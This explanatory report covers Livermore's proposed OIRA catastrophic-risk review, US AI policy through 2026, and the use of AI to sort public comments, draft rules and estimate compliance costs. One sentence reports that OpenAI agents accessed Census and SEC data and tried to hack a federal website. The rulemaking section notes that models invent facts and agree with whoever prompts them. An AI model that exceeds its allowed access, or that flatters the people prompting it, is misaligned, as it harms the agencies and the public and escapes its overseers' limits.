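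Livermore's psychological explanation is that people tend to ignore very small probabilities and avoid thinking about terrible events they feel unable to prevent. They may also play down a danger because they dislike the remedy, and many find close government supervision of technology intrusive. But he admits that people overestimate vivid dangers, and films have made some catastrophes very vivid.

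Livermore returned to imagined dangers in a talk near Paris in December 2023. According to the abstract (Paris IAS, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), visions of AI futures from paradise to extinction had begun to influence policy, though they reveal more about human fears and regrets than about the technology. This is in slight tension with the 2022 essay, which used one such vision, the indifferent superintelligence, to show what was at stake. If he is right, psychology could lead officials to worry about the wrong AI risks as easily as it could lead them to overlook those that deserve attention.

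Livermore's political and psychological arguments imply that asteroids should be among the most neglected risks. But NASA had taken on the job of planetary defense. In Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Murphy mentions that NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022 and changed its orbit. This is only one case, but it suggests that having a responsible agency, which AI lacked in 2022, can outweigh the other two causes.

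### The proposed review

Livermore proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review, which the president would launch by executive order, and supplies draft wording for the order. OIRA would convene a working group from across the government, and each agency would send it a preliminary plan for identifying and examining catastrophic risks within the agency's mandate. The public would then comment, and the group would recommend reforms within 300 days of the order.

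The group could recommend new rules for agencies to consider, laws for Congress to pass, research to fund and changes to cost-benefit methods. Livermore expects a large initial effort followed by periodic updates, because the government has a backlog of risks it has never examined. He wants Congress to pay for extra staff, since OIRA already struggles with its ordinary work.

Under the draft wording, agencies would examine risks within their mandates, so an AI risk outside every agency's mandate could be missing from every plan. The draft does list AI among the catastrophic risks, and the working group could address it directly. But if no agency had the necessary powers, the group would have to ask Congress for a law, which is probably the slowest route.

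Livermore values public comment because of two earlier OIRA projects. OIRA opened the 2003 Circular A-4 to comment and peer review, and he thinks this helped it last. The Obama administration developed its estimate of the social cost of carbon internally, and critics objected to the secrecy.

He also insists that the review aim for the largest net benefits rather than follow the precautionary principle. Unlike Phillips-Robins, he gives an institutional reason, which is that OIRA's staff and traditions are built around net benefits. When Trump told OIRA to cap regulatory costs and ignore benefits, critics called the policy irrational and inconsistent with the office's mission, and they might say the same of a precautionary review.

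Murphy supports the proposal even though he is skeptical of cost-benefit analysis. He finds some of the monetary values it assigns badly strained, such as the value of reducing prison rape, and thinks the numbers can obscure value judgments. But he says the proposal "sounds terrific", partly because the review would use the method to prompt action rather than block it.

### What OIRA's earlier experiments achieved

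OIRA has prompted agencies to act before. Starting in 2001, Graham, then its head, sent agencies public "prompt letters" asking them to consider particular measures. Livermore thinks the most successful one urged the Food and Drug Administration to require trans-fat content on food labels. Others were about off-center car crashes and defibrillators in workplaces.

Livermore counts a dozen letters in his essay, while the 2009 memo gives fifteen, the last in April 2006. Either way, they were few compared with the rules OIRA reviewed. The memo was also more critical than the essay, pointing out that OIRA had no duty to write the letters, agencies had no duty to answer them, and there was no money for the work. In January 2003 OIRA used one to ask agencies to consider 49 regulatory reforms, almost all of which came from the regulated industries, so a tool meant to counter inaction can evidently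 serve lobbies too.

President Obama's "regulatory lookback" was more systematic. His order gave agencies 120 days to submit preliminary plans for reviewing their existing rules, and they eventually identified several hundred changes with projected net savings of billions of dollars. Livermore concedes that neither Obama's effort nor Bush's had overwhelming results, and that the agencies might have done more good by spending the time on other work. Both efforts also had political uses. Bush wanted to look less hostile to regulation, and Obama wanted to answer the charge that his agencies regulated too much.

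These examples show that OIRA can initiate action when a president wants it to. They are weaker precedents for AI, because the agencies involved already had the relevant powers. The Food and Drug Administration already regulated food labels, and agencies in the lookback were revising their own rules. Livermore gives no example of OIRA finding an agency to handle a risk that no agency was responsible for.

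OIRA is also very small. According to a passage quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *Regulatory Capture and Agency Inaction*, it had about 50 full-time staff, and regulatory agencies spent about 7,000 times as much as it did. These figures are old, but in 2022 Livermore was still calling the office chronically underfunded.

### Could cost-benefit review block an AI rule?

If the working group recommended a rule, an agency would still have to get it past OIRA and the courts. Cost-benefit analysis could make this harder, because the cost of slowing AI development may be easier to estimate than the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, but it seldom stops a rule by itself. Agencies withdraw about 6 percent of the rules they submit to OIRA, sometimes for political reasons, and OIRA formally returns fewer than 1 percent. Many analyses are only a few pages long, and agencies often write them after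 settling the rule, so OIRA has little information to use in its review. If a president badly wants a strict rule, OIRA is unlikely to block it.

Courts have usually accepted an agency's choices if it gives reasons for them. They have upheld a data-collection rule meant to help prevent financial crises even though the agency described that benefit only in words. An agency regulating AI could argue in much the same way.

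But Graham and Noe think judges are becoming more demanding. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. Graham and Noe expect courts to read words such as "appropriate" in a statute as requiring a rule to do more good than harm. They cite a 2026 decision in which a federal court in Texas struck down a rule on merger notifications, partly because the Federal Trade Commission had not shown that the rule's benefits bore a reasonable relationship to its costs.

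A break-even calculation might not satisfy such a court, because it doesn't show that the rule would reduce the risk by enough. But lack of legal authority may be the greater danger. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts leave major economic and political issues to Congress, so an ambitious AI rule based on an old statute about something else would be vulnerable even if its benefits far exceeded its costs.

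### What changed by late 2026

In October 2023, Livermore gave a talk in Rennes on the American and European approaches to AI, both of which he thought had difficulties. The abstract, *Alignment, Innovation, and Regulation* (Paris IAS, 2023), describes the US as "innovation-forward", with little explicit role for government, and the EU as proposing heavy government involvement to align the technology with social values.

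The US government has since become much more involved. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) links the shift to Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and says OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber increased the concern. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled risks and work with companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that the order also asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release.

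In September, the White House announced an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry. Robles (2026) reported in the Nextgov article *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference at the time for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Nextgov also reported that month that OpenAI agents had accessed Census and SEC data and tried to hack an Education Department website.

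The government is now paying attention to AI. Livermore's account allows for this, since he expected officials to respond to visible crises. Their concern grew after they saw what models could do to computer networks. Officials could still miss a danger that gave no such warning.

AI risk also comes closer to having a responsible agency, though a weak one. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) assesses the safety of new AI systems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. It is supposed to be independent, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

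Livermore worried that inaction escapes cost-benefit analysis, but the new arrangements show that some kinds of action escape it too, a gap his essay did not address. OIRA reviews agencies' rules, so a presidential order or an agreement with companies doesn't normally trigger its review. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework that followed the June order a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the government had not published it by mid-October. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Waiting 30 days delays useful products and may reveal dangerous flaws, but this route doesn't require anyone to compare the two. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related call for verifiable evidence about AI in place of "institutional faith".

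A Catastrophic Risk Review would also have to compete for analysts. Trump extended OIRA's review to independent agencies in February 2025, which added to its work. In 2009, Revesz and Livermore had advised against full review of those agencies and suggested that OIRA help only when a member of the agency asked. The wider government has lost staff, and in August 2025 the federal chief information officer said the administration hoped AI could make up for some of the losses. Newhouse (2026) reports in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that AI already has a growing role in writing rules.

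The president's priorities are a further obstacle. Korte (2026) reports that in July the Trump administration had 702 cuts to regulations in the pipeline. The order to repeal ten rules for each new one also makes any AI rule harder to issue, whatever its benefits. Livermore's proposal needs a president who wants to look for new problems, because OIRA can make that search more rigorous but can't make a president want it.

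Pressure may come from Congress instead. After large Democratic gains in the November 2026 midterms, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicted more congressional oversight of AI companies. Hearings could make AI a higher priority for an agency, but it would still take a statute to give the agency a clear duty to regulate catastrophic risk.

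## What can AI do in regulators' own work, and what has Livermore said about it?

Livermore's writing on AI as a tool for regulators is mostly about reading public comments. He began writing about this before chatbots could draft a rule, because agencies were receiving more comments than their staff could read. When the EPA proposed tighter limits on smog and soot in 1996, it received about 50,000 comments, a large number at the time. A similar proposal on smog alone drew more than 430,000 in 2014, and the Clean Power Plan drew 4.3 million.

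Livermore, Eidelman and Grom (2018), in *Computationally Assisted Regulatory Participation*, describe two difficulties agencies face in reading public comments. The "haystack problem" is that staff may miss one serious objection among thousands of short messages, and a court may then strike down the rule because the agency never answered it. The "forest problem" is that people who read comments one at a time can miss a pattern across all of them. For example, if hundreds of small businesses each mention the same side effect in passing, readers may not notice how often it comes up.

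### Reading comments by computer

Eidelman and Grom worked at FiscalNote, a firm that analyzes government data. They and Livermore used a program to score nearly 3 million comments on 1,445 rules from the first seven years of the Obama administration. Each comment's score was its percentage of positive words (such as "useful") minus its percentage of negative ones (such as "harmful"). They then compared the average score for each rule with the political leanings of the agency's career staff. Other researchers had estimated those leanings by asking officials how they would have voted on 14 questions before Congress.

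Agencies whose staff were further from the political middle received more negative comments. The score fell by 0.03 for each unit of distance from the middle, and the most extreme agencies were about 0.5 units away, so the gap between them and the most moderate was

0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015

or about 1.5 percentage points. This is a small effect, and the statistical model explained only 2 percent of the variation between rules. Livermore told the University of Virginia School of Law that the study showed a correlation, not a cause. Its main value is as a demonstration that software can detect a weak pattern in more text than anyone could read.

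Livermore and colleagues tried to address the haystack problem by applying FiscalNote's "gravitas" score to the Clean Power Plan comments. The score ranks comments by features such as length, attachments, complexity of language and number of arguments. The top comment was a 274-page submission from two environmental groups, with 73 exhibits. But a form letter from South Carolina also ranked in the top five, because someone had sent more than 30,000 signed copies as one set of images.

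Livermore and colleagues calculate that sorting all 4.3 million comments by hand, at ten seconds each, would take more than 10,000 hours. A simpler tool that removes duplicates would save most of that time. The EPA apparently removed duplicates before posting 34,388 comments, which one person could sort in about 96 hours. Livermore and colleagues suggest improving the score by training software on the comments that agencies chose to answer in the past. This would fit an agency's needs better than counting pages, but the software would also miss the kinds of comments that staff had wrongly overlooked.

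For the forest problem they used a topic model, which infers subjects from words that tend to appear together. It treats each topic as a set of probabilities for words and each comment as a mixture of topics. The probability of finding word w in comment d is then

P(w | d) = Σ P(w | k) × P(k | d)

where the sum runs over all topics k. The software looks for the topics that best explain the words people actually wrote. With 20 topics, one combined "carbon tax", "fee" and "dividend", which matches a known proposal to tax carbon and return the money to citizens. Nuclear power appeared in two topics, one with "waste" and "radioactive" and the other with "construct", "credit" and "baseline". An official could guess from this that some people feared nuclear plants while others wanted the rule to give them more credit. It is still a guess, and Livermore and colleagues warn that an analyst can use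 this freedom of interpretation to steer the results. They think the danger is greatest when the analyst works for the government.

Livermore and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is a comment period with two rounds. Software would map the arguments after the first round, and people could respond to each other in the second. They doubted that agencies would do this unprompted, since courts punish an agency for ignoring a strong argument but not for missing a trend. A president could order it and have OIRA enforce the order. Agencies also lacked the skills for cost-benefit analysis when Reagan required it in 1981, and they developed them. But Livermore and colleagues recognized that a president might hesitate because public participation is hard to control, whereas cost-benefit analysis is technical and OIRA discusses much of it with agencies in private.

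### Fake and machine-written comments

In 2021 Livermore and six co-authors wrote *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. They distinguish three types of comments that people often confuse. Mass comments are comments submitted in unusually large numbers, especially identical or nearly identical copies organized by a campaign. Computer-generated comments have content that software produced. Malattributed comments carry the name of someone who did not submit them.

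All three seem to have occurred in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which limited how internet providers could treat different traffic. The commission received almost 22 million comments by the deadline, of which about 6 percent were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 arrived in the same second. The published version of the report, *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), cites the New York Attorney General's finding that 9.3 million comments used false identities, including over seven million from one submitter. The Attorney General counted 18 million fake comments in total, including millions that a broadband industry campaign paid for, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

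Livermore and his co-authors nevertheless concluded that such comments were not a crisis "at this time". They knew of no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules. This makes sense if agencies weigh arguments instead of counting votes, because repeating a bad argument does not make it stronger. ProMarket (2021) objected that the report took the viewpoint of agency staff and understated the damage to self-government. The authors had interviewed agency officials and did not claim that the sample was representative. The objection is fair, although the report recognized that false comments can hurt the people whose names are used and weaken public trust.

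The Conference then adopted its own recommendations, *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). It advised agencies to group duplicates with software, label comments they know a computer wrote, and let people disown comments sent in their names. It also recommended that they use tests such as reCAPTCHA to check that a human is submitting each comment, and disclose when a final rule relies on a comment they know to be computer-generated or falsely attributed. The Conference did not address how much the number of comments on each side should matter.

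Chatbots have made several of these measures less effective. Bridget Dooling, one of Livermore's co-authors on the report, and Febrizio tested ChatGPT for Brookings. Given a simple request, it wrote several paragraphs against a Labor Department proposal, comparable to a campaign's form letter, and it quickly reversed the position when they asked. Software that looks for copies will have trouble if a chatbot words every comment differently. A reCAPTCHA test may show that a person sent a comment, but not who wrote it. And someone who asks a chatbot to help express a sincere opinion still has a right to comment. The 2021 conclusion that there was no crisis came before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the situation now.

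### From sorting comments to drafting rules

Livermore's list of publications, which runs to 2024, includes a paper on interpreting language models in empirical legal research but none on agencies using these models to write rules. He does not appear to have published a view on that since. Agencies have moved well beyond the uses he discussed in 2018.

In summer 2025, the *Washington Post* obtained a plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis report that DOGE expected to save 93 percent of the staff hours. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. At that speed, reviewing the 34,388 posted comments on the EPA's Clean Power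 Plan would take less than six minutes. The expected wave of proposals had not reached OIRA when Ascher and Lewis wrote.

Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, mentions reports that the Department of Transportation was planning to draft proposed rules with Google's Gemini. Officials hoped to have drafts in minutes or even seconds. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. The EPA plans to use AI to sort and categorize comments under human supervision, which is more modest and closer to Livermore's proposals.

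In *AI-Generated Regulation*, Raso (2025) compared a final rule drafted by a language model with the one the Department of Transportation issued. The model's draft explained too little, and its recommendations depended too much on how many commenters supported a position and too little on their evidence. The model was better at summarizing the comments. Newer models can probably write a fuller draft, but giving too much weight to the number of supporters would be a serious flaw if it persists. An agency that relied on such a model would be treating comments as votes, even though anyone can now produce them easily.

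### Can a chatbot estimate the cost of an AI rule?

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, is the closest thing to a test of AI in cost-benefit analysis of AI regulation. Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours a company would need to follow three rules. One was a proposed Commerce Department rule requiring developers of advanced AI models and owners of very large computing clusters to file quarterly reports with the government. The other two were California rules on privacy risk assessments and automated decisions. The table gives hours per company in the first year.

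| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI reporting | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |

Rinehart takes the results as a sign that official estimates are too low. All three models predicted higher ongoing costs for the California rules than the official study did. But for the federal rule, ChatGPT's first-year figure was below the official one, Grok's was close to it, and Claude's was four times ChatGPT's.

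The official figure of 333 hours per company is also uncertain, because it depends on how many companies have to report. The Commerce Department estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for zero to 15 companies, and Rinehart divided by 15. If only five companies had to report, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each, which is not far from Claude's answer.

The test can show an analyst how widely plausible estimates vary, and the models' lists of tasks might reveal a cost the agency forgot, such as staff training. Nobody compared the estimates with the hours companies actually spent, so the test can't show which one is right. Asking a model to play a compliance officer may also lead it to repeat industry's complaints. Trade groups had already told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low.

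Official estimates do not set a high standard, however. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found one paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Researchers could test the models better by applying Livermore and Revesz's advice to compare old forecasts with results. They could give the models rules whose actual costs are known but do not appear in the training data, and see whether the models' errors are smaller than the agencies'.

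For the federal AI rule, even a fourfold disagreement makes little difference. If 15 companies each spent 1,140 hours at $100.61 an hour, the wage the Californian study used for lawyers, the total would be about $1.7 million a year. On the earlier break-even assumptions, the rule's benefits would equal that cost if it reduced the yearly chance of everyone in the United States dying by 1 in 2.6 billion. This leaves out other possible costs, such as delays or leaked trade secrets. It is harder to judge whether quarterly reports would make a catastrophe less likely at all, and Rinehart did not ask the models that.

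### Which tasks can an agency hand over?

Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Ascher and Lewis point out that language models are prone to similar errors, because they invent facts, lose track of information in long documents and tend to agree with the person prompting them. Courts already require an agency that relies on a mathematical model to explain its assumptions and methods, so Ascher and Lewis infer that an agency relying on a language model would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, and why it trusted the output. They expect lawsuits over how much human involvement the law requires.

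Sorting comments is the easiest use of AI to defend. A federal appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach an agency's duty to consider comments, and a bad AI summary could create the same problem. But agencies already pay fairly inexperienced contractors to read comments, so AI only has to do better than they do. Ascher suggests testing it on comments from past rules and comparing the results with the agency's analysis. Missing an objection does much more harm than a false alarm, so it would be safer to use the software to set the order in which staff read comments than to exclude any from their reading.

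AI can also help staff find evidence, provided they can check what it finds. In Ascher's example, a lawyer can easily verify a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision, but not its claim that the rule fits every relevant one. A model is therefore more useful for suggesting studies and counterarguments than for confirming that the agency has missed nothing.

Cost estimates are harder to check, but rough ones can help officials decide where to look. Reeve Bull, another co-author of the 2021 report, describes in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, how Virginia's AI tool flags existing regulations with high costs or low benefits for closer review, though he would not rely on its analysis alone. Even as a first screen, such a tool could unfairly single out rules whose benefits are hard to express in dollars. It also finds only rules to cut, so it would not address the inaction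 that worries Livermore unless someone also used it to look for missing rules.

Dooling's objection applies most strongly to drafting. Ascher quotes her warning that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Officials who write out the case for a rule may discover that it is unsound, but if they receive a polished draft, they may approve it without working through the argument. They can avoid much of this danger by writing the draft themselves and asking a model to criticize it.

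The case for AI is weakest when an agency has to choose values, such as how much weight to give future people or harm abroad. Officials can use a model to see how the result changes under different discount rates, but they should choose the rate themselves and defend it publicly. Ascher and Lewis cite a court that insisted responsibility for policy stays "with the agency rather than the computer". These choices are easy to miss even in a short analysis by a human. Rinehart's ten-year cost totals use what he calls the federal discount rate of 2 percent, which OMB had withdrawn the month before.
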